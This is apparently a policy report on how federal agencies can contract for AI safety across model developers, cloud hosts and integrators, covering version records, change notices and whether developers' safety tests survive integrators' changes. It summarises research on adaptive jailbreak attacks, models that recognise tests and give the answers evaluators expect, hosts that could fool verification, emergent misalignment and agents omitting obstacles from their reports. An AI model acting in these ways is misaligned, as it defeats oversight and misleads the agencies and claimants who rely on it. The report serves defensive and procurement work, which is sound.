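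Audit logs that satisfy a security assessor can still be useless for investigating a harmful answer. GSA's June draft, as BSA describes it, required audit logs that avoided capturing actual government data. That protects claimants' privacy, but an investigator would lack the prompt that led to the harmful answer. A safety condition needs to name the firm that must keep the full exchange, under the agency's control, for a stated period.

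GSA's final clause lets the government retest a model but makes no one responsible for doing it. Will reports that the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. BSA had objected to the June version because agencies could use undisclosed benchmarks as often as they liked, and because many contractors lacked the tools to support such tests. Its objections about frequency and tools are reasonable, but publishing safety tests in advance would let a developer train its model to pass them. Commenters at the listening session also said that a model may recognise a test and give the answers evaluators expect, a problem that affects developers' tests as well as agencies'.

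The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". If one agency suspends use of a faulty version, that version remains available to every other customer. Only the host or the developer can withdraw it more widely, and the clause does not require a developer that handles no Government Data to do so.

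The final clause has its own small shared-responsibility rule. If compliance depends on how someone configures and deploys the model, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This should help an agency with filters and instructions, which the integrator controls, but it does not address testing before release.

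BSA wanted GSA to go much further and make the government ultimately responsible for complying with the truthfulness and neutrality rules when it operates a model that the contractor did not develop. In its comments on those rules, BSA argued that firms delivering a finished service cannot change a model's performance, that customers increasingly choose the model themselves, and that software documentation is enough to explain who does what, as it is in cloud security. BSA is right about what these firms can change, but its comparison with cloud security is weaker, because there an independent assessor has tested the provider's documented claims that the agency relies on. For a safety condition, BSA's approach would make the agency responsible for work that only the developer can do, with only the developer's documents to rely on.

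### M-26-04 and vendors that did not train the model

Agencies already have instructions for getting information about a model from a firm that did not develop it. They are in OMB Director Vought's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explains how to apply the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality when buying language models. The memorandum does not deal with dangerous capabilities, but its division of paperwork would suit a safety condition.

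What a reseller or integrator can provide, Vought writes, depends on the "willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate" through it. Every solicitation for a language model must nevertheless request four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, which the developer typically writes
- a model, system or data card, which also comes from the developer
- resources that help users, such as tutorials
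- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

A vendor that did not train the model can forward the first two and set up the last itself. An agency that wants more may ask about training, safety filters, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and evaluation results. One item on this optional list applies only to vendors that are not the developer. They would disclose the controls they have added to change the model's outputs, such as filters, system instructions and fine-tuning.

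A safety condition should require the integrator to describe its own instructions and filters. An integrator may struggle to get a developer's test results, but it knows its own instructions and filters completely and needs nobody's permission to describe them. An agency that requests only the minimum M-26-04 requires receives the developer's general account of the model and may learn nothing about what the integrator did to it.

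M-26-04 puts no duty on the developer, and Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

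Vought still allows agencies to consider the disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. The benefits agency could therefore give a better rating to a bidder whose chosen model has a system card reporting tests for dangerous capabilities, and the developer would not have to sign anything.

### What the developer's documents prove

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, and it is the most useful document an integrator can get without the developer's help. It typically summarises how the model was trained, its test scores, the risks the developer found and the safeguards the developer added. The card is reasonable evidence that the developer tested the version it names, but the agency cannot learn from it whether the tests were hard enough or how the model behaves inside the integrator's application.

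The developer's published safety framework shows only what the developer said it would do, so it is useful mainly when compared with the system card. If the framework calls for testing a model's skill at cyberattacks before each release and the card reports no such test, the integrator can ask the developer about the missing test. The integrator should keep a dated copy of the framework, since the developer can rewrite it at any time.

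An attestation makes a person responsible for the statement, though it proves only that the person was willing to sign. FedRAMP warns cloud providers that submitting false statements to the government, or causing someone else to submit them, is a crime. A developer's executive who signs a statement knowing that the integrator will give it to an agency probably runs a similar risk, and has more reason to check the facts than someone writing a web page.

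GSA's June draft accepted attestations, but BSA complained that it called for a signature from an individual "with appropriate authority" without explaining who had that authority or what form the statement should take. BSA asked for a standard template. The draft also did not say how often contractors had to show compliance or what would trigger that requirement, so they could not tell whether one attestation at award would cover the whole contract. The final clause still accepts attestations from subcontractors, so an agency that cares who signs and when should specify both in its order.

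The executive responsible for releasing the model should sign the statement for a safety condition, because an integrator's compliance officer has no first-hand knowledge of the developer's tests. The statement should name the model version, the capabilities tested and the edition of the framework the developer followed. A new statement with each version would be better than an annual one, since a developer may release several versions in a year.

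BSA also proposed that GSA accept certain documents as valid attestations, including FedRAMP packages, marketplace terms, the compliance pages on providers' websites and SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor examines whether a firm's controls worked over a period of months. A contractor that reasonably relied on these would have met its duty unless it actually knew of a breach. The proposal is fair for a data clause, because several of the documents deal with how a firm protects data. If it were used for a safety condition, an integrator could satisfy the agency with documents that contained no evidence about the model's behaviour.

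An audit report is evidence only of what the auditor examined. Some commenters on the June draft wanted GSA to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that a firm has procedures for handling AI risks, but a firm with good procedures can still release a dangerous model. The best evidence would be an outside expert's report on the developer's tests, like the assessor's report in FedRAMP. An integrator cannot commission such a report without the developer's consent, but it can ask whether the developer already has one and will share it in confidence.

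### The table for the caseworkers' assistant

The benefits agency can attach a completed table to its task order, which binds the integrator to its share of the duties. Without an agreement with the developer, the integrator can promise only to do its own work and deliver documents.

| Duty | Who does the work | What the integrator can promise the agency | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Developer | The system card for the version in use, and an attestation if the developer will sign one | Whether the developer will test the next version |
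| Refusal training | Developer | The system card, and a check of requests that caseworkers are likely to make | Whether a new version will refuse the same things |
| Input and output filters | Host and integrator | A list of settings, including any filter it has switched off | Whether the host will change its filters |
| System instructions | Integrator | The full text, and notice of changes | Nothing important |
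| Access control | Host, integrator and agency | The host's FedRAMP materials and a list of user permissions | Whether the agency promptly removes staff who leave |
| Logging | Integrator, with the host recording calls | Full exchanges, stored under the agency's control | Faults that only other customers have seen |
| Retesting after a change | Integrator | Results for the assistant on sample cases | New tests for dangerous capabilities, which need the developer |
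| Withdrawal of a bad version | Integrator, on the agency's order | A tested plan for switching to another version | Whether the developer will warn anyone |

The agency should ask bidders to complete the table before award. An integrator that leaves out the attestation may not have requested one, and the agency can have it ask the host. If the developer has refused, the agency must decide whether a published system card is enough for an assistant that drafts letters for caseworkers to check. It might accept the card for this assistant but still require a signed statement for a system that acts without a person's approval.

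## Recording which model and version the contract delivers

A system card or an attestation describes one version of a model, so it helps an agency only if the agency knows which version its staff are using. A task order that names a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, doesn't identify the version, because the developer, the host or the integrator can change the underlying model. GSA's clause requires the contractor to report some of these changes within seven days, counted from when the contractor identifies the change rather than when it happens.

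### Why a product name does not identify a model

In June 2026, Microsoft's retirement schedule for Azure listed GPT-4o under more than one version date, so an order for "GPT-4o" could have meant several different models. The version of 13 May 2024 was due to retire on 1 October 2026, and Microsoft suggested GPT-5.1 as the replacement. An agency that followed this suggestion would have moved to a model from another generation.

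Some model names are aliases, which a developer or host points at whichever version it currently prefers. When the alias is pointed at a new version, an application that calls it gets that version without any change to its code. Automatic upgrades have the same effect on an application that started with a fixed version.

One product can also use several models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Two caseworkers could ask such a product similar questions and get answers from different models. Integrators build routers too, often to save money on easy requests. Their applications may also call a second model for a side task such as summarising a file. In the benefits agency's assistant, the summarising model might matter more than the one that drafts letters, because a caseworker checks the letter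 but may not reread the file.

A host may serve a compressed copy of a model. The usual method, quantisation, stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The copy often behaves much like the original, but the developer may have tested only the original for safety. The risk of a host serving an untested copy is greatest with open-weight models, which any host can compress without asking the developer.

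The models Microsoft offers also vary by region. An integrator might build and test its application in a commercial region, then find that the government region has only an older version of the model.

### How long the cloud hosts keep a version

Azure customers with standard deployments can choose among three update policies, according to Microsoft. A deployment can move to each new default version, move only when its current version retires, or never move and stop working on the retirement date. The first policy is a poor fit for a safety condition because the model can change while the old version is still available, as Microsoft (2026) explains on its support forum. The second delays the change but can still give the agency a model it has not evaluated. The third causes an outage instead of a change of model, which is worse for caseworkers but ensures that the agency notices.

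Microsoft says that customers of Azure's government cloud can "start with a particular model version and stay on it". They can stay only until the version retires, so the agency still needs the retirement date for its region.

Amazon changed its rules for retiring Bedrock models in 2026. For models launched since 7 September, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to the model card, which may give an earliest retirement date. The card also gives the notice period, which is six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. For older models, AWS promises at least 12 months on the service in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Some new models are exceptions, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's own lifecycle.

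Under the older rules, requests to a retired model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer, and AWS does not move customers to a new model automatically. Customers who leave an ageing model unused for a long time may lose access to it before it retires. An integrator that keeps an older version in reserve, in case the new one has problems, should use it now and then.

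Google's documentation in 2025 also distinguished fixed versions of Gemini from aliases that moved to newer versions. On its Vertex AI cloud service, fixed versions typically had retirement dates about a year after release.

AWS warns that its retirement date for a model may differ from the developer's. Notice periods differ too. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told users of its own platform that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, which Zava counts as 61 days' notice. An agency that buys directly or through an order-taking reseller may therefore get much less warning than one that uses a model with six months' notice on Bedrock. The contract should record the retirement date for the service the agency uses.

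### Checking from outside which model a host serves

An agency that chooses a fixed version still relies on the host to serve it. Researchers have developed statistical tests for checking this that need only the model's answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. A model normally words its answer differently each time, so a single pair of answers proves nothing and the test compares many samples.

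With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the researchers' best test had a median detection rate of about 77% against altered models, including compressed and fine-tuned copies. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. A correct model name was therefore weak evidence of what a customer would get, though the results don't show that the 11 firms cheated their customers, since a software fault or an undisclosed setting can also change the answers.

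A dishonest host would be harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines ways a host could avoid detection, such as substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognising test prompts and answering those with the real model. Tests based on text alone were unreliable against these tactics and against lightly compressed copies. Log probabilities, the numerical scores a model gives to possible next words, are better evidence of substitution, but many services don't provide them and they vary somewhat with the hardware.

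An agency more often needs to know whether its model has changed since last month, which is easier to test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer, Taïani et al., 2025) shows that repeatedly requesting a single word fragment can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. This method also depends on log probabilities. It can show that something changed, but not whether the change made the model less safe.

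The integrator has no reference copy of its own for a closed-weight model. If the developer sells the same version directly, the integrator could send the same prompts to the host's service and the developer's and compare the outputs. The prompts should be invented, because sending real case files to the developer would make it a handler of Government Data.

Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger check using trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its weights without revealing them, and the host's hardware could confirm that the loaded weights match it. Both the host and the developer would have to agree, so an agency is more likely to get this check if it asks before award.

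### The seven-day notice in GSA's clause

According to Will, the final clause requires the contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of a "material change that materially increases" output bias. The contractor must also report changes that weaken guardrails or behavioural constraints, make outputs less truthful or worsen the model's performance. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. The agency may have been using the changed model for some time before the contractor identifies the change.

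The drafts also required advance notice of changes. GSA's March version gave contractors 30 days after award to disclose every AI system they used, and required 30 days' written notice before a planned material change to what they had disclosed. It set the same notice period for adding a new service provider. The June draft added a definition of "material change" and renamed the section "Change Notification", according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

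BSA objected that cloud and AI services change continuously and that a 30-day wait could delay urgent security patches. It proposed requiring prompt notice after an emergency patch and letting contractors announce other changes in their ordinary release notes. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* warned that under the March draft, small businesses might struggle to keep up with notices if their AI vendor updated its platform often.

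The point about patches is sound, and a safety clause should have an exception for them. But release notes are a poor substitute for a notice to the agency, because someone must still work out which changes affect the agency's deployment, and the integrator is better placed to do that. BSA also wanted to limit "material change" to changes that harm security, data handling or functions the customer relies on. That definition might not cover a model that had become more willing to explain how to make a weapon.

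The final wording has a different gap, which is that it covers only changes for the worse. A new version can also become more dangerous by becoming more capable. If a replacement is much better at finding software flaws but has the same guardrails, the seven-day rule does not clearly require notice. A safety clause should require notice of every version change and leave the decision about retesting until after the notice.

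Under the clause, a contractor that plans to discontinue or replace a model must first use reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new versions, with documentation, for at least 30 days if the version is major and 15 if it is minor. Zava doesn't read this as a guarantee of access. Developers also choose their own version numbers, so one firm's minor release may change a model's behaviour more than another firm's major one.

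When an integrator uses a cloud-hosted model, the looser rule for retirements that a third party controls will usually apply instead of these minimum periods. The time the agency actually has for evaluation then depends on how much notice the host gives and how soon it offers the successor.

### Finding a change that nobody announced

Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a change either. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), one fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of use. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It also misrouted a much smaller share of requests on Bedrock. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because its own evaluations didn't detect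 the decline users were reporting.

An integrator would have had little chance of diagnosing those faults, but it could have noticed the answers getting worse. The practical method is to send the assistant the same set of invented cases every week and compare the answers with earlier ones. The integrator should run the tests through the complete application, because a change in the host's filters can alter the answers even if the model stays the same. Complaints from caseworkers are also useful if someone records the time and model version with each one.

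GSA's clause gives the integrator little incentive to test, since an integrator that never tests may never "identify" a change it would have to report. The government can test the deployed system itself, but the agency would need staff and test cases. It would be better for the task order to require the weekly tests and start the notice period on the day a competent tester would have found the problem.

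The clause can also help with routers, because it requires the contractor to supply a summary of the system's model-routing decisions, to the extent that the system records them. BSA had worried that a similar term in the June draft could force companies to disclose proprietary routing logic. A version record needs only the name of the model that answered each request, so it can leave that logic out.

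### What federal AI inventories record

Most civilian agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The common template for the 2024 inventories had fields for a use's purpose, stage of development and contract number, but none for the model version. An agency could put the version in a free-text field, but an annual list would be out of date once the model was replaced. The Food and Drug Administration's chatbot, Elsa, could keep the same name and stated purpose in an inventory after its move from Claude to Gemini. The contract number is still useful because an investigator can use it to find the contract file, where the agency can keep a better record.

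### The fields in a contract record

The integrator should complete a record for each model in the application, including models that only summarise, filter or check, and add a new entry whenever a model changes. For products without an existing federal security authorisation, BSA wanted GSA's disclosure rule to cover only the models "primarily responsible" for the contract's outputs. That would keep the list short, but it might leave out the summarising model in the caseworkers' assistant.

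| Field | What to record | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer and full version identifier, with no alias | Host's console or documentation |
| Location | Host, region and type of deployment | Integrator |
| Update policy | Whether the version can change automatically, and when | Integrator |
| Alterations | Compression, fine-tuning or other changes to the weights | Host and integrator |
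| Role | The task the model performs and any rule for routing requests to it | Integrator |
| Surrounding software | Versions of the system instructions and filters | Integrator and host |
| Dates of use | First and last day on which the version answered agency users | Integrator's logs |
| Retirement | Earliest retirement date, notice period and likely replacement | Host |
| Safety evidence | System card or attestation for this exact version | Developer, through the integrator |
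| Agency evaluation | Start date, end date and decision | Agency |

The integrator can fill in most of the fields without the developer's help. The alterations field is the hardest, because the host may decline to say whether it has compressed the model. If so, the integrator should write "host declined to answer" instead of leaving the field blank, so that the agency can decide whether to accept the uncertainty.

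A further paragraph in the illustrative safety clause could make the record binding. As before, this is not agency text:

> (i) Version record. The Contractor must keep a dated record, containing the fields listed in the schedule, of each Covered Model version that produces output for the Government. The Contractor must not use an alias or automatic upgrade without the Contracting Officer's written consent. The Contractor must give notice at least 30 days before changing a version, or within two business days after an emergency change. If another firm makes a change without notice, the two business days run from the date the Contractor learned of it or would have learned of it by performing the tests in the schedule.

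The 30-day period would be difficult for an integrator whose host gives little warning. Most of Bedrock's newer models come with six months' notice, which is plenty of time, but models with 45 days' notice leave the integrator about two weeks to choose a replacement and notify the agency. An integrator that can't accept those terms should choose a model with a longer notice period.

### Days of unevaluated use in a year

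Suppose the model behind the caseworkers' assistant changes three times during the one-year order, and the benefits agency needs 30 days to evaluate each new version. Each replacement is worse at something, so the seven-day rule applies. If the integrator identifies each change on the day it happens but takes the full seven days to report it, caseworkers use the new version for 7 + 30 = 37 days before the agency finishes its evaluation. Over three replacements, caseworkers spend 111 days, or 30% of the year, using versions the agency has not finished evaluating.

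The table changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that the replacements are far enough apart for the evaluations not to overlap.

| Situation | Unevaluated days per replacement | Days in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator identifies the change at once and reports it on day seven | 37 | 111 |
| Integrator takes 14 days to identify the change, then seven to report it | 51 | 153 |
| Agency can test the successor for 15 days before the change | 15 | 45 |
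| Agency can test the successor for 30 days before the change | 0 | 0 |
| Agency suspends the assistant on day seven until it finishes evaluating | 7 | 21, plus 90 days without the assistant |

The host's notice may be longer than the agency's evaluation and still leave too little time, because the agency can't start evaluating the successor until it is available. If a host gives 45 days' notice and the integrator spends a week passing it on, 38 days remain, which is enough for a 30-day evaluation. But if the successor becomes available only 20 days before the old version retires, the agency will finish its evaluation 10 days after the retirement.

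When the agency gets no early access, shortening the evaluation saves more time than shortening the notice period. Cutting notice from seven days to one would save 18 days over the year, while cutting the evaluation from 30 days to 10 would save 60. To work that quickly, the agency needs its test cases and scoring method ready before the change, and should keep them outside any vendor's tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026, and Zava notes that the Claude version retired the same day.

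## Judging whether the developer's safety tests still apply after an integrator's changes

An agency can have a complete version record, including a system card for the exact version in use, and still lack safety results for its own system. The developer tests its model alone or inside software it built. The integrator then adds instructions, documents, tools and filters, and sometimes alters the weights. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, therefore treats safety as a property of the model, the scaffolding and the environment together.

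Developers publish capability tests, which measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. They also publish behaviour tests, which measure how it responds to requests, such as whether it refuses to help with an attack. Most of the recent experiments on integrators' changes concern refusals, and they show that one sentence in the model's instructions can sometimes affect refusals as much as retraining does.

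### System instructions

Nearly every integrator writes system instructions, the standing text that a model receives before each user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight types of instruction, such as "answer directly" or "refuse unsafe requests", and kept the users' requests the same. They separated a model's ability to recognise unsafe requests from its general readiness to refuse. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake, then

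d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means that it refuses both more readily.

Instructions mainly changed c. All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" instructions, where c averaged 0.30, than under the "answer" instructions, where it averaged 0.55. At those averages, a model with a typical d′ of 2.4 would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the "refuse" instructions, and about 74% and 4% under the "answer" instructions. A developer's refusal rate therefore does not carry over to an application with different instructions, but its evidence that one model recognises unsafe requests better than another is more likely to carry over. The results are weakest for the three frontier models, which the researchers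 tested on no more than 30 requests each.

Instructions can have far larger effects when combined with a record of earlier work. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which an agent had already taken three harmful steps, then asked them to choose the next step from two safe and two unsafe options. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe option. Adding one ordinary-sounding sentence to the instructions raised their rates of unsafe choices to 91–98%. When the earlier steps were safe, every model given the same sentence chose an unsafe option at most 8% of the time.

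An integrator that tested this sentence only in fresh conversations would have found nothing wrong. The scenarios were artificial, and Rodríguez Salgado switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where the provider allowed it, so the rates in real work may be lower. A retest should still include long work records, some containing mistakes.

Instructions can also improve a model's behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An integrator that gets the model from a cloud host does not get Codex's instructions. Its assistant for caseworkers might draft a decision letter without mentioning that a medical report was missing from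 the file, unless the integrator wrote similar instructions and checked that they worked.

Some safety instructions do little, so an agency should ask the integrator for measurements of an instruction's effect as well as its text. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that instructions about persona or format deeply changed the models' internal processing, while safety instructions barely changed it.

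### Retrieved documents

Many government applications use retrieval, which finds passages in the agency's files and adds them to the model's input. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that even a safe model given safe documents could give unsafe answers.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) looked for the cause by asking five open-weight models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents contained the answer. Ministral 3 8B answered 26% of the questions correctly without documents and 91% with documents that contained the answer. Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer made Qwen 2.5 less safe and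 Phi-4 slightly less safe, but not the other three. Random documents produced the safest behaviour, so longer input alone does not explain the earlier finding.

These models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a frontier model may resist better. But the content of the documents clearly matters, and only the integrator and the agency know what is in them. The benefits agency's manuals are unlikely to discuss explosives, but they may explain which errors in a claim trigger a fraud check. The integrator should find the most sensitive passages and test whether the assistant reveals them to staff who should not see them.

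### Tools and agent loops

In an agent loop, a model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, often repeating these steps many times before it answers. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) placed four GPT models inside five published sets of scaffolding for scientific work. They sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests, first plainly and then through an automated attack that rewrote each request in response to the model's answers.

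| Model | Plain requests, model alone | Plain requests, with scaffolding | Adaptive attack, model alone | Adaptive attack, with scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

The figures are the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in three attempts, and the ranges cover the five sets of scaffolding. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, handled plain requests equally well with and without scaffolding, which suggests that developers are improving. Under attack, however, all five sets of scaffolding made it less safe. A system card reporting that this attack works on 2% of requests would badly mislead an integrator whose own system fails on 30%.

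The cause is unclear. Switching off the tools in two of the systems changed the results only slightly, so the tools are probably not the main cause. The evidence is also limited because Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination and used GPT-5.5 rather than chemists to judge the answers.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a larger study, found much smaller effects from simpler scaffolding. Gringras scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A basic agent loop and a design in which a second copy of the model criticised the first each changed the average score by less than two percentage points. A design that split each task among several calls to the model lowered it by 7.3 points. This task-splitting design also affected models in opposite directions,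 making Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on the sycophancy test and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

Part of the 7.3-point fall came from the test's question format, because the task-splitting design dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could by itself move a score by roughly 5 to 20 points. An agency comparing a developer's score with an integrator's should check that both used the same question format and scoring method.

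The two studies are compatible. Gringras asked mostly ordinary questions through generic scaffolding, while Lee and colleagues sent harmful requests through specialised systems, some of which were under attack. An integrator can reasonably expect a simple loop to leave a model's everyday behaviour about the same on average, but has no basis for assuming that the model's resistance to attack will also stay the same.

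Scaffolding also affects capability results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's methods for preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. In November 2026, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in the setup with OpenAI's methods, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

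The same problem could affect tests of dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack skill. A developer that tested with poor memory management might report that the model fell short of a worrying level, and the same weights might then exceed that level when an integrator runs them with better software.

### Filters

Developers often report results for a model with its filters switched on. In an automated test reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 attack prompts succeeded against an unprotected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4% succeeded once filters checked the inputs and outputs. The model is now old, but a difference this large shows why results with filters are very weak evidence about a system without them. OpenAI likewise believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face,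 a website for sharing AI models.

Some protections also need information that a cloud host may not supply. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. If the host does not flag users in the same way, the model may never receive the signal that triggers those refusals. The integrator should ask the host which of the developer's safeguards run on its service, and ask the developer for test results with and without them.

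Adding a filter is safer than removing one. If the added filter only blocks or flags text, the developer's results for the unfiltered model remain a reasonable worst case, and the integrator mainly has to check that the filter does not block legitimate work.

### Compression

A compressed copy of a model may refuse requests more often than the original, less often, or about as often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with 4-bit copies, which store each weight in about a quarter of the space. The Llama 3.2 3B copy complied with 34.8% of attack prompts, down from 45.0%, but also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. When Kaya forced the opening words of a harmful answer, the Qwen 2.5 3B copy continued it 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The third model showed no significant change, and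 none of the three did under milder 8-bit compression.

Good general performance does not show that a copy is safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and compression method. In nine, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score rose by more than eight points.

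Neither study covered a model above about seven billion parameters, so the size of the risk for frontier models is unknown. Kaya found that the effect depended on the particular rounding errors in each copy, and that two copies of the same size could behave differently. Whoever compresses a model therefore has to compare that exact copy with the original, and this should hold for larger models too. For a cloud-hosted model, the host normally does any compression. An integrator that cannot find out whether the host has compressed the model should test the service as if it had.

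### Fine-tuning

Researchers had shown by 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. The most thorough recent evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models, ranging from 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets to produce 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

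The type of data mattered most. Fine-tuning on general instructions with helpful answers usually weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. Training a small set of added weights on the general instructions raised this to 34–59%, and full fine-tuning on the same kind of data raised it to 54–84%. Repeating the same training with a different random starting point could change the result by up to 26 points, so an integrator has to test the copy it will deploy.

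An integrator should not assume that narrow task data is safe, either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models, including Llama 3.1 8B, became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on one of the same mathematics datasets, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B. Differences in training or scoring may explain the disagreement, but an agency cannot tell in advance which result its system will resemble.

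Cao and colleagues also examined why refusals weaken. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It still worked almost perfectly in all 138, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The models' internal states still contained the information about harm, but it no longer led to a refusal.

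This makes repair more plausible. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training on 100 harmless examples could severely weaken a model's refusals and that training on a few safety examples could restore them. According to *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for such repairs, the options range from a patch that takes less than a minute to hours of retraining, depending on what the practitioner can access. An integrator that fine-tunes a closed-weight model through the developer's service cannot edit the weights directly, so it may have to repeat the training with safety examples mixed in.

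Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter more than the code.

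*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that later researchers have found the effect across model families and sizes. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. A test that measures only refusals can miss both kinds of behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds that the misbehaviour varies by question, so a short test may also miss it.

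Suppose the integrator plans to fine-tune the caseworkers' assistant on old decision letters, many of which wrongly denied people benefits. No experiment shows that this would cause emergent misalignment, but the results for incorrect advice are a good reason to remove the wrong decisions before training and to test the assistant afterward on subjects unrelated to benefits.

### Which developer results are likely to carry over

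A developer's finding that a model cannot do something dangerous is more likely than most test results to hold after an integrator's changes, if the developer tried hard enough to draw out the ability. This requires strong scaffolding, many attempts and tests in which refusals do not hide what the model can do. An integrator's instructions or filters are then unlikely to give the model a skill that the developer could not find. The finding is less reliable if the integrator adds specialised tools or data. One set of scaffolding that Lee and colleagues tested raised GPT-5.2's score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 76%. A developer's estimate of the most a model can do also becomes outdated as scaffolding improves after testing.

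Comparisons between models carry over less reliably to the integrator's application. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, Phi-4 was the safest model both with and without documents, but Qwen 2.5 went from third safest without documents to least safe when the documents contained the answer. A developer's behaviour tests can help an agency choose which models to try, but the agency should compare the finalists inside the application.

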